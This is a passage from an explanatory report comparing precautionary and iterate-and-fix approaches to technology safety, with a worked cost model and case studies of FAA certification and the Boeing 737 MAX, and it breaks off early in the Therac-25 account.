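# Precautionary and iterate-and-fix approaches to safety in technology development

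## Two ways of making a technology safe

Companies and regulators make new technologies safe in two broad ways. Under a precautionary approach, a developer must provide evidence that a technology is acceptably safe before anyone uses it, even if nobody is sure it would do harm. Under an iterate-and-fix approach, the developer releases the technology early, watches how it fails, and fixes the problems in later versions. Airliner makers and drug companies mostly work under precautionary rules, while web companies mostly iterate. There is no settled approach for self-driving cars and general-purpose AI models, and much of the argument over how to govern them is about which approach their makers should adopt.

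Before a metal bracket that holds an engine to a wing carries its first passenger flight, the manufacturer calculates the loads on it, pulls samples until they break, shakes others through the equivalent of years of flights, and gives the records to an aviation authority, which must approve the design. If the bracket fails in the air, people die, and fixing the design afterwards doesn't help them. A mistake in a new payment button on a shop's website is much easier to undo. A programmer can write the button in the morning and show it to one visitor in a hundred by the afternoon. If orders drop or complaints arrive, she switches the old button back on, having annoyed perhaps a few dozen customers. Testing the button for months first would cost the shop more than the fault.

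The two cases differ in their stakes and in how much people can know in advance. *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making* (Harremoës, 2003) describes two extremes of technological development: trial and error, which rests on observed association, and "design", which rests on knowledge of causes. The bracket's maker can learn a great deal before use because engineers understand how metal fatigues and breaks. No comparable theory predicts how a million shoppers will react to a button, so the shop has to try it and observe what they do.

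### The basic terms

*Harm* is a loss that people want to prevent, such as death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm in some conditions. A crack in an aircraft bracket is a hazard, although it hurts nobody while the aircraft is parked. A payment page that accepts a second click while the first payment is still going through is also a hazard, although it only double-charges customers who click twice. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is, so a remote chance of a crash can be a larger risk than a near-certain double charge.

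A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The bracket's maker might argue that the part will outlast a given number of flights between inspections, and attach the test records. Web companies rely more on *staged releases* and *rollbacks*. In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group first and widens access if no serious fault appears. In a rollback, it withdraws the new version and restores the previous one.

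An *audit* is an independent check of whether a product, process or organisation meets a stated criterion. AI companies use *evaluation* to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor may use evaluation results as evidence, but a company that tests its own model and publishes the score has not been audited, because nobody independent has compared the score with a stated criterion.

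### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statements of the precautionary approach come from environmental policy, where people call it the precautionary principle. They differ a good deal in what they require.

Governments adopted a weak version at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, a state facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The principle covers only environmental threats above that threshold of seriousness, and a government may still decline a measure for other reasons, such as excessive cost.

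In January 1998 a group of 32 activists, scholars, scientists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It drops the earlier requirements that the threat be serious and the measures cost-effective. The participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people to prove afterwards what had injured them.

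Small changes to this wording matter. In an Econlib article on risk and safety, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky quote San Francisco's 2003 law, which follows the Rio sentence closely but omits the word "cost-effective".

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not object to the weak version, but in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he attacked the strong one. He read it as requiring regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objected that such a rule forbids every course of action, including the regulation it seems to require, because regulation carries plausible risks too. Long testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good drugs for patients who need them, a problem that economists call drug lag. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to use more coal.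 Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

Sunstein illustrates the problem with arsenic in American drinking water. Lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save more than 100 lives annually, or as few as six. Researchers dispute how much regulatory spending damages health, but at one death for every $7 million, the most pessimistic estimate he cites, the same $200 million could cause as many as 30 deaths. Higher water bills might also lead households to use contaminated private wells. A regulator who must avoid every plausible risk therefore could not choose either limit.

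*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) uses psychology to explain why people nevertheless find the principle useful as a guide. People feel losses more keenly than equal gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is benign. They therefore see the dangers of a new technology and overlook the dangers of doing without it.

This objection is hard to answer when precaution is treated as a universal rule, but it is much weaker against a law that names a product, a harm and the evidence that will be enough. An aviation authority that demands load tests on a bracket is not trying to avoid every risk in society, and its engineers can tell the maker when to stop testing. Such a law still causes delay, and the drug-lag argument applies to it in full, but people can weigh that delay against the law's benefits.

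The Wingspread group also had part of a reply. Shortly after the sentences Sunstein quotes, their statement calls for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". Anyone who examined these honestly would find the risks of regulation, but the group did not supply a way to weigh one set of risks against another. Sunstein accepts that the principle may do practical good where officials neglect distant dangers. In his 2003 article, he also refers readers to a volume of case studies, which Harremoës co-edited, on governments that reacted too slowly to real risks, including asbestos, sulphur dioxide and the drug DES.

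### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, spent years arguing for the opposite policy. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people who demand a guarantee against error before any trial can do nothing new, since nobody knows how a new thing will turn out. First models are rarely reliable. They improve because users run into faults and makers remove them, so a society that permits fewer trials leaves more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because the developer has to rule out one hypothetical harm after another.

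Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, preventing harms before they occur, with *resilience*, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties once they arise. He wanted a balance in which society guards against the most likely or most dangerous harms and relies on variety to cope with the rest. For example, he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply, because a country with several energy sources can respond when one goes wrong.

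Wildavsky turned the argument into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The sociologist James Short describes the theory and its implications in a long review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). Wildavsky wanted policymakers to judge a technology by its net benefit rather than by a standard of "no harm", because the same object brings both safety and danger. His "rule of sacrifice" holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. He preferred anticipation only where people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If either condition was missing, he thought, more resilience and less anticipation would work better.

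That exception is larger than the tone of the book suggests. In their Econlib article, the two Wildavskys say that anticipation requires knowing the kind of harm, its probability and a remedy that does not make matters worse. They think these requirements are often impossible to meet. Engineers meet them fairly well for the aircraft bracket, so even on Wildavsky's terms it is a case for testing first. Resilience also has requirements, chiefly wealth, knowledge, communications and organisations that can respond to a problem nobody foresaw.

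Short accepted that much vital knowledge comes only from use, but he disputed Wildavsky's inference that the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers because societies grow safer even as new hazards keep arriving. Short replied that part of the gain in health came from public-health monitoring, which might not have existed if governments had not anticipated trouble. Long-run figures on life expectancy cannot separate the effects of experimentation and regulation, since rich countries did both at the same time.

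Some of his other objections apply directly to iterate-and-fix as a business practice. The people harmed by an experiment are often not those who gain from it. Backup systems help only if they fail independently, and in large, tightly connected systems they may not. Some damage cannot be repaired, and Short feared that abuse of the biosphere might be approaching a point from which it could not recover. Trial and error makes the world safer only if companies' short-term interests favour learning from mistakes, an assumption that he said "has not often stood up to empirical inquiry". This last objection may be the most difficult for a method that depends on failure reports, because a company can profit from not collecting them.

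The philosopher Max More turned the case for experiment into a rival principle, which he called proactionary. *The Proactionary Principle*, a page on the Extropy Institute's website, places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. They should judge risks by the available science rather than popular perception, count the losses a restriction would cause along with the opportunities it would close off, and keep their measures proportionate to the probability and size of the impact. Much of this is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. More's sharp disagreement with the Wingspread group is over which side loses when evidence is limited, as it usually is for a new technology.

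However, More advised giving irreversible or persistent impacts priority over transient ones (reproduced in Econlib, 2007), which brings him close to the Rio delegates. The same passage also gives more certain threats priority over less certain ones. A speculative catastrophe is both irreversible and uncertain, so the two rules conflict in the case where people most want guidance.

Interests probably explain some of the dispute. Holbrook and Briggle's *Knowing and acting* (2013) compares the two principles and suggests that how much knowledge people want before acting is likely to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. In its fossil fuel example, corporations that profit from production and escape the full burden of contamination benefit from acting sooner, while people who worry about their water benefit from waiting.

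### Collingridge's dilemma

Both approaches face a difficulty that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time it is widely used and its effects are visible, firms, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A precautionary regulator therefore asks for evidence when the least is available, while a company that iterates gets the evidence, but possibly too late to change the technology easily.

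The bracket and the button mostly avoid this dilemma. The bracket's maker can use test rigs and theory to learn much of what would otherwise come only from accidents. The shop learns about the button only from use, but can replace it in a minute, however many people have seen it. Asbestos had neither advantage, because the diseases it causes take decades to appear, and by the time doctors had traced them to asbestos, builders had put it into walls all over the world.

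Collingridge's own remedy was "intelligent trial and error". He wanted developers to move in small steps, keep decisions decentralised and designs flexible, learn quickly, and limit the damage from each mistake. He also wanted them to avoid technologies whose design makes this impossible. His position thus partly supports both approaches, because he favoured experiment but only with technologies that can be developed in this way.

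### A worked comparison

A small calculation helps show where the disagreement lies. The model and all its numbers are illustrative and were invented for this comparison.

Suppose that a company has a product ready and can either release it now or test it first. With probability p the product has a serious flaw. The flaw costs each user h dollars of harm per day, N users have the product while the flaw persists, and the company needs t days to find and repair it. The expected loss from releasing first is:

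p · h · N · t

Testing first removes a fraction c of that loss, since no test catches everything. It also holds the product back for d days, during which each of the M people who will eventually use it forgoes a benefit worth b dollars a day. Testing is worthwhile when what it saves exceeds the cost of delay:

c · p · h · N · t > d · b · M

Let p = 0.1, N = M = 1,000,000, t = 5, c = 0.5, d = 30 and b = $0.10. The delay then costs 30 × $0.10 × 1,000,000, or $3 million, however bad the flaw is, while the other side of the inequality varies enormously.

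| Case | Expected loss without testing | What testing saves | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $1 per user per day, released to everyone | $500,000 | $250,000 | $3 million |
| Harm of $100 per user per day, released to everyone | $50 million | $25 million | $3 million |
| Harm of $100 per user per day, released to 1% first | $500,000 | $250,000 | $3 million |
| One loss of $10 billion, probability 0.01, whatever the number of users | $100 million | $50 million | $3 million |

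If the harm is $1, the company should release and repair. If the harm is $100, it should test, provided its only alternative is to release to everyone at once. The two options are equally good when the harm is $12.

A staged release reverses that conclusion. If only 10,000 people have the product while the company looks for the flaw, the expected loss falls a hundredfold, and testing again costs more than it saves. Making the other 990,000 people wait five days costs $495,000, about a sixth of the cost of the 30-day delay. The saving depends on the flaw appearing in the small group. A flaw that strikes one user in 100,000 on any given day has only about a 40 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 people in five days.

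The last row describes a different kind of danger, such as an engineered organism that could escape from its first field trial and spread. Releasing the product to 1 percent of users first achieves nothing here, because that release can do all the damage. Testing costs $3 million and saves $50 million, and even a poor test that removed 3 percent of the danger would cover the cost of the delay. But this result depends heavily on the assumed probability of 0.01. If the true figure were below 0.0006, the original test would no longer pay, and nobody can tell those two figures apart by observation for an event that has never happened. Sunstein warned against fixing on a terrible outcome and ignoring its probability, but in this case the probability is unknown.

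Much of the older debate is about how large these quantities are. Drug lag is the cost of delay, d · b · M. Wildavsky doubted that c is often large, since testers cannot look for what they have not imagined. Collingridge expected repair to take longer and cost more as people come to depend on a product, which raises t. The model leaves out the unfairness that troubled Short, because it adds up dollars regardless of whether the people who suffer the harm are the people who enjoy the benefit.

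An iterate-and-fix approach therefore suits products whose failures do little damage to each user, come to light quickly and can be fully put right by the maker. It can also suit products with more serious failures, if the maker can limit the first version to a small group that is still large enough to expose the fault. Testing first is worth the delay when a failure would be serious and a staged release cannot contain it, provided that a working test exists. Many products carry risks of both kinds. A bank, for example, can check before launch that its new app cannot lose deposits, and rely on the first thousand customers to find confusing menus. The hardest case is a very large possible loss with c close to zero. Thirty days of testing then achieve almost nothing, and the developer has to redesign the product until someone can test or contain it, or else keep it off the market.

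## Airliner certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the precautionary rules for airliners and must approve a new type before its manufacturer may deliver any. Everyone agrees that the main harm is people dying, usually when the whole aircraft is lost.

Engineers can test an engine bracket on its own, but they can't test every combination of an airliner's sensors, computers, hydraulics and pilots, which affect one another. Certification still has to cover these interactions. It failed to do so for the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes less than five months apart.

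### Grading what can go wrong

The US rule for aircraft systems, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations, leaves manufacturers some freedom in how they show compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one method the agency accepts.

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems must do, such as slowing down on the runway or showing the pilots their airspeed, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The effects can be very different, because pilots know there is a problem when the airspeed display is blank but may act on a false reading. The engineers also look for functions that could fail together because one computer performs them all. They start early in the project and revise the assessment as the design develops.

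The FAA calls each bad outcome on the resulting list a failure condition, which is roughly what this report has called a hazard. Engineers grade each condition by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else on board, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

| Grade | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
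| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too busy to fly reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

There is no limit on how often a failure may happen if it has no effect on safety, such as a dead seat-back screen. The other limits are average rates per flight hour. Engineers predict how many times a failure will happen over the life of every aircraft of the type, then divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly.

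The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly 10 percent of them came from the design of aircraft systems. So they wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each less than one occurrence in a billion hours. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers.

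The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. It is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to each failure condition separately. If all the aircraft of one type flew a total of 300 million hours, one catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.3 times, but a hundred of them would cause about 30 crashes. The FAA does not treat such limits as targets for the accident rate. It says it has kept them because aircraft designed by the whole method have proved acceptably safe in service. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA does not accept the design just because the calculated probability is one in a billion.

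### Designing to the limit

Before any calculation, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA makes a few narrow exceptions, for instance for failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to occur. Several failures count as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so a backup does not help much if the fault that disables the main part can also disable the backup.

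Engineers analyze combinations of failures by drawing a *fault tree*. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through its possible causes, marking whether the causes must occur together or any one is enough. The following example is invented, but its proportions match those of an FAA example.

Suppose that pilots lose control of the aircraft only if a main pump fails when its backup is already dead. The main pump fails once in a million hours. The backup fails equally often, but nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is dead at any given moment is at most 1 in 1,000. Both failures have to occur, so the engineers multiply:

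10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The design just meets the limit. If mechanics tested the backup only every 10,000 hours, the probability of the accident would be ten times the limit, which is why some maintenance intervals become a legal condition of the aircraft's approval. If both pumps drew power from one cable that breaks once in 10 million hours, the accident could result from either the cable breaking or both pumps failing. The engineers would add the two probabilities and get about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit. Relying on one cable would also violate the rule on single failures, so the designers would have to add a second cable whatever the calculation showed.

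Pilot errors are harder to include in a fault tree because the FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate their probability. Its guidance instead lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them. A failure that would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing may therefore get a less severe rating if they can reliably correct it, which brings a looser limit on its probability and less demanding analysis.

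### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

A manufacturer cannot replace all this by running the finished system to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough, because that would take far too long.

Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate r would have managed it only 5 percent of the time:

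e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A thousand aircraft would still need about 340 years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. A more practical test of 10,000 hours, over a year of continuous running, would show only that the system fails less than about three times in 10,000 hours. That rate is 300,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

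Even those hours count only if the test resembles real flying and nobody changes the system. Fixing a fault changes the system slightly, so engineers then have to justify counting the earlier hours as evidence about the new version. The same arithmetic limits what test miles can show about self-driving cars.

Fault trees offer a way around this for hardware. Nobody can observe a failure rate of one in a billion, but a supplier with thousands of pumps in service can observe a rate of one in a million, and if components fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to get the probability that they all fail. This is harder for software, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes and will both go wrong on an input that exposes one. Different teams can write separate versions, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*,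 have little doubt that this improves reliability. But they warn that engineers cannot simply assume the versions fail independently, and that it is very hard to say how much the second version helps.

### Judging the process

The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. For complex ones, it recognises that engineers may be unable to identify every possible state, or to run all the tests even if they could. Regulators therefore also look at how the manufacturer developed the system. For complex systems, manufacturers use *development assurance*, a planned effort to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this effort should be.

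The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that DO-178C requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which lets authorities such as the FAA audit the work. Traceability means that a reviewer can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it, and can trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. For example, if the computer must reject an impossible airspeed, the reviewer should be able to find the code that does so and the result of testing it with such a value. Reviewers can therefore spot requirements that were left untested, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that may do something unintended.

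According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers check airliner software mainly by reviewing the code, analysing it with automated tools and testing it, and they make very little use of mathematical proof. The work is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers rather than software by itself, and it judges a program by the job it does in a particular aircraft.

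The obvious criticism is that a good process does not prove a low failure rate. An inspector can confirm that two engineers reviewed every line, but she cannot work out from that how many failures to expect per billion hours. The best reply is that, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in *verification*, the step in which engineers check that the finished system meets its specification and safety requirements. This record is impressive evidence for such ordinary methods, but it comes from past aircraft. It can support a failure-rate estimate for a new aircraft only if its makers work as carefully on a similar kind of system.

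Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern accidents instead to *validation*, the step in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. If the requirements are wrong, software that meets them perfectly can still crash the aircraft. Their main example is the 737 MAX.

### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The size and position of the engines made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

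MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down when it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, in which they received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews.

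On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, worked out what was happening and told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches they had used to cut its power.

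Another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. Thirteen minutes after take-off the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

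Some people blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. Investigators also found that photographs the mechanic offered as evidence of his repair showed a different aircraft. But both Lion Air pilots had thousands of hours on 737s, as did the Ethiopian captain, and manufacturers are supposed to allow for foreseeable maintenance mistakes. The crew of the successful flight to Jakarta recovered from the fault with the help of a third pilot, whom most flights do not carry, so their recovery doesn't show that Boeing could count on other crews to do the same.

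### How one sensor passed

Long before the 737 MAX, the FAA (1988) had advised that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing, or significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope with the consequences. On the MAX, a false reading from one sensor had both effects.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction. Federal guidelines, which the committee cites along with the international Joint Authorities Technical Review, assume that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In its own hazard assessments, Boeing concluded that a reaction time of more than ten seconds could be catastrophic. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds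 to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a flight simulator.

The test pilot's slow reaction was a direct warning about the assumption that kept MCAS out of the highest grade, though one pilot's reaction does not establish how most pilots would behave. Most airline pilots would be at a further disadvantage because they did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing did not give the result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and the committee concedes that no rule required it to.

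The committee's records show how the problem went uncorrected over the following years. In 2013 Boeing decided to present MCAS as part of an existing function rather than a new one, to avoid extra cost, certification work and pilot training. In 2015 its engineers questioned the reliance on a single sensor. On 30 March 2016 the leaders of the MAX programme approved a redesign of MCAS, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all mention of the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA agreed. That June, Boeing staff asked what false sensor data would do to MCAS, and whether a pilot could counteract it if it activated repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns and did not investigate the others thoroughly. The programme's chief engineer later told the committee's investigators that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it used one sensor or that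 it could activate repeatedly.

People at Boeing had imagined the danger behind these crashes fairly precisely more than two years before the first one. So Wildavsky's usual objection to testing in advance, that people cannot look for dangers they have not imagined, does not explain the crashes.

Bloomfield and Rushby place the failure in the validation of requirements, because nobody had dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a single faulty sensor. However, according to the House committee's evidence, Boeing's internal requirements were that MCAS should "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and should not interfere with recovery from a dive. MCAS did both in both crashes, so the engineers had a suitable requirement and failed to check the design against it. But a tester cannot measure whether an interaction is "objectionable". A more useful requirement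 would have specified what MCAS may do when its sensor is wrong, and how long an unprepared crew may take to notice.

### Who checked

The FAA delegates some of the checks on a new airliner to the manufacturer's own employees, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing these employees, known as authorised representatives, had to decide whether designs met the FAA's requirements while Boeing paid their salaries.

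In 2013 one of the representatives the FAA relied on agreed with the plan to describe MCAS as part of the older function. A representative was also among those who later raised valid concerns about false sensor data and repeated activation. He raised them within Boeing but did not report them to the FAA, which never learned of them. No specific rule required him to report them.

Delegation saves a regulator time, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know their own design best. But the House committee quotes an FAA employee who complained in 2019 that the agency was delegating a safety assessment of the Boeing 787 only because it could not keep up with Boeing's delivery schedule. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

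More direct checking by the FAA would not have been enough, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the staff who did the checking. On the MAX, managers rejected the advice of 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, about protecting the rudder cable. On the 787, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wing fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the design on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

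The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, defended the order of events. He told the committee's staff that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they do not deliver anything the FAA has not approved. One of his officials disagreed, saying that by the time Boeing told the FAA, the company could say that scrapping the wings would cost millions of dollars. The law still required approval before use, but Boeing had made refusal expensive, which is a small version of Collingridge's dilemma.

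The committee called the result regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. One party's staff wrote the report, and phrases such as "culture of concealment" are their judgement, but the dates, emails and test results do not depend on it. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee rejected this defence, arguing that the regulations needed repair if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

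### Learning from accidents

Aviation also relies on learning from failure, even with all this evidence before use. When an airliner crashes, investigators try to reconstruct the whole chain of events, not just the last mistake. Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on Lion Air flight 610 within a year of the crash. The report covered MCAS, the faulty sensor, the mechanic's repair, the earlier flight and the gap in the maintenance log.

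Such findings can lead to corrections beyond the part that failed. In October 2019 the FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the sensor, because for almost ten years it had failed to complete and keep the records its own manual required. Investigators and regulators also found new safety problems in the MAX while it was grounded. The aircraft was still out of service when the House committee reported in September 2020, although people had expected a quick software fix.

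Grounding an aircraft is aviation's closest equivalent to a software rollback, and for the 737 MAX it came late. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second, when China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. A web company can withdraw a suspect version within minutes and lose little if the suspicion proves wrong. Grounding a fleet strands passengers and costs airlines a lot of money, so an aviation authority has a reason to wait for more evidence, which in this case came from the second crash.

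People in aviation could also have learned from the flight to Jakarta, on which no one died. If the captain had written down what the stabiliser did and how his crew stopped it, the next crew would have had a remedy. Learning from near misses depends on people reporting them and on someone acting on the reports. In the draft survey of FAA staff, 49 percent of respondents did not believe that the agency would address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report them.

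In 2015 the FAA adopted a more cooperative policy towards companies that break its rules, favouring counselling and training over fines in the hope of dealing with the underlying causes of violations. Companies may be more open with a regulator that does not punish them, but they may also take it less seriously. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification staff fell by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019, and that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy was achieving its goals.

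### The new rules

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. One section required the FAA to make manufacturers document technical details, the ways a system can fail, and how quickly pilots respond. The FAA added this requirement to its guidance in August 2024, when it also amended section 25.1309. Some of the other changes dated back to 2010, when an advisory group recommended revising the rule.

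The new guidance would have raised difficult questions about MCAS. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct a failure should now verify that the aircraft gives them the intended warning. On most MAX aircraft, the alert meant to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed did not work, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after it knew this. The manufacturer should also verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. It should consider what happens if they respond late or not at all, and should not rely on them as a substitute for a properly designed system.

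The FAA still does not ask for the probability that the crew will make a mistake, because it does not think anyone can calculate it. Specialists have to judge, using a simulator if necessary, whether pilots will cope. Boeing had run such a simulation in 2012, so the guidance will help only if manufacturers pass on the results that count against their designs. The guidance also does not end delegation, since the FAA addresses it both to its own engineers and to the outsiders it appoints to check compliance.

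## Approval of medical devices and medicines before use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls which medicines and medical devices companies may sell, mainly to prevent death or injury to patients. But most patients are already ill, so keeping a good treatment from them can also lead to deaths. Aircraft regulators rarely face this problem, because passengers can usually fly on an older model.

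### The missing safeguards of the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, used lawsuits and government records to reconstruct how the machines, only 11 of which were in use, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987.

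The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and the X-rays then passed through a filter that spread and weakened them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The worst hazard was that the strong beam could be switched on with no target or filter in front of it.

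AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. An interlock is a device that stops a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had developed that software over several years from the code of a still older machine, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20.

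The Therac-20's hardware had masked errors in the old code, so years of use were weaker evidence of the code's reliability than they might have seemed. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. Leveson and Turner report that he traced this to the same programming error that had killed two patients in Texas. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

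AECL had carried out a hazard analysis in March 1983, with a fault tree like those used for airliners. The analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and of it selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying either number. These numbers are as demanding as the probability targets for aircraft, but AECL had very little evidence for them. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had run for 2,700 hours. By the arithmetic for failure-free testing, even 2,700 hours without a failure would show only that the software failed less often than about once in 900 hours.

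### Six overdoses and a series of repairs

The first known victim was a woman in Marietta, Georgia, who felt a burning heat during treatment in June 1985. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could fail to spread its electron beam, and its engineers said it could not. The woman lost a breast and the use of her arm.

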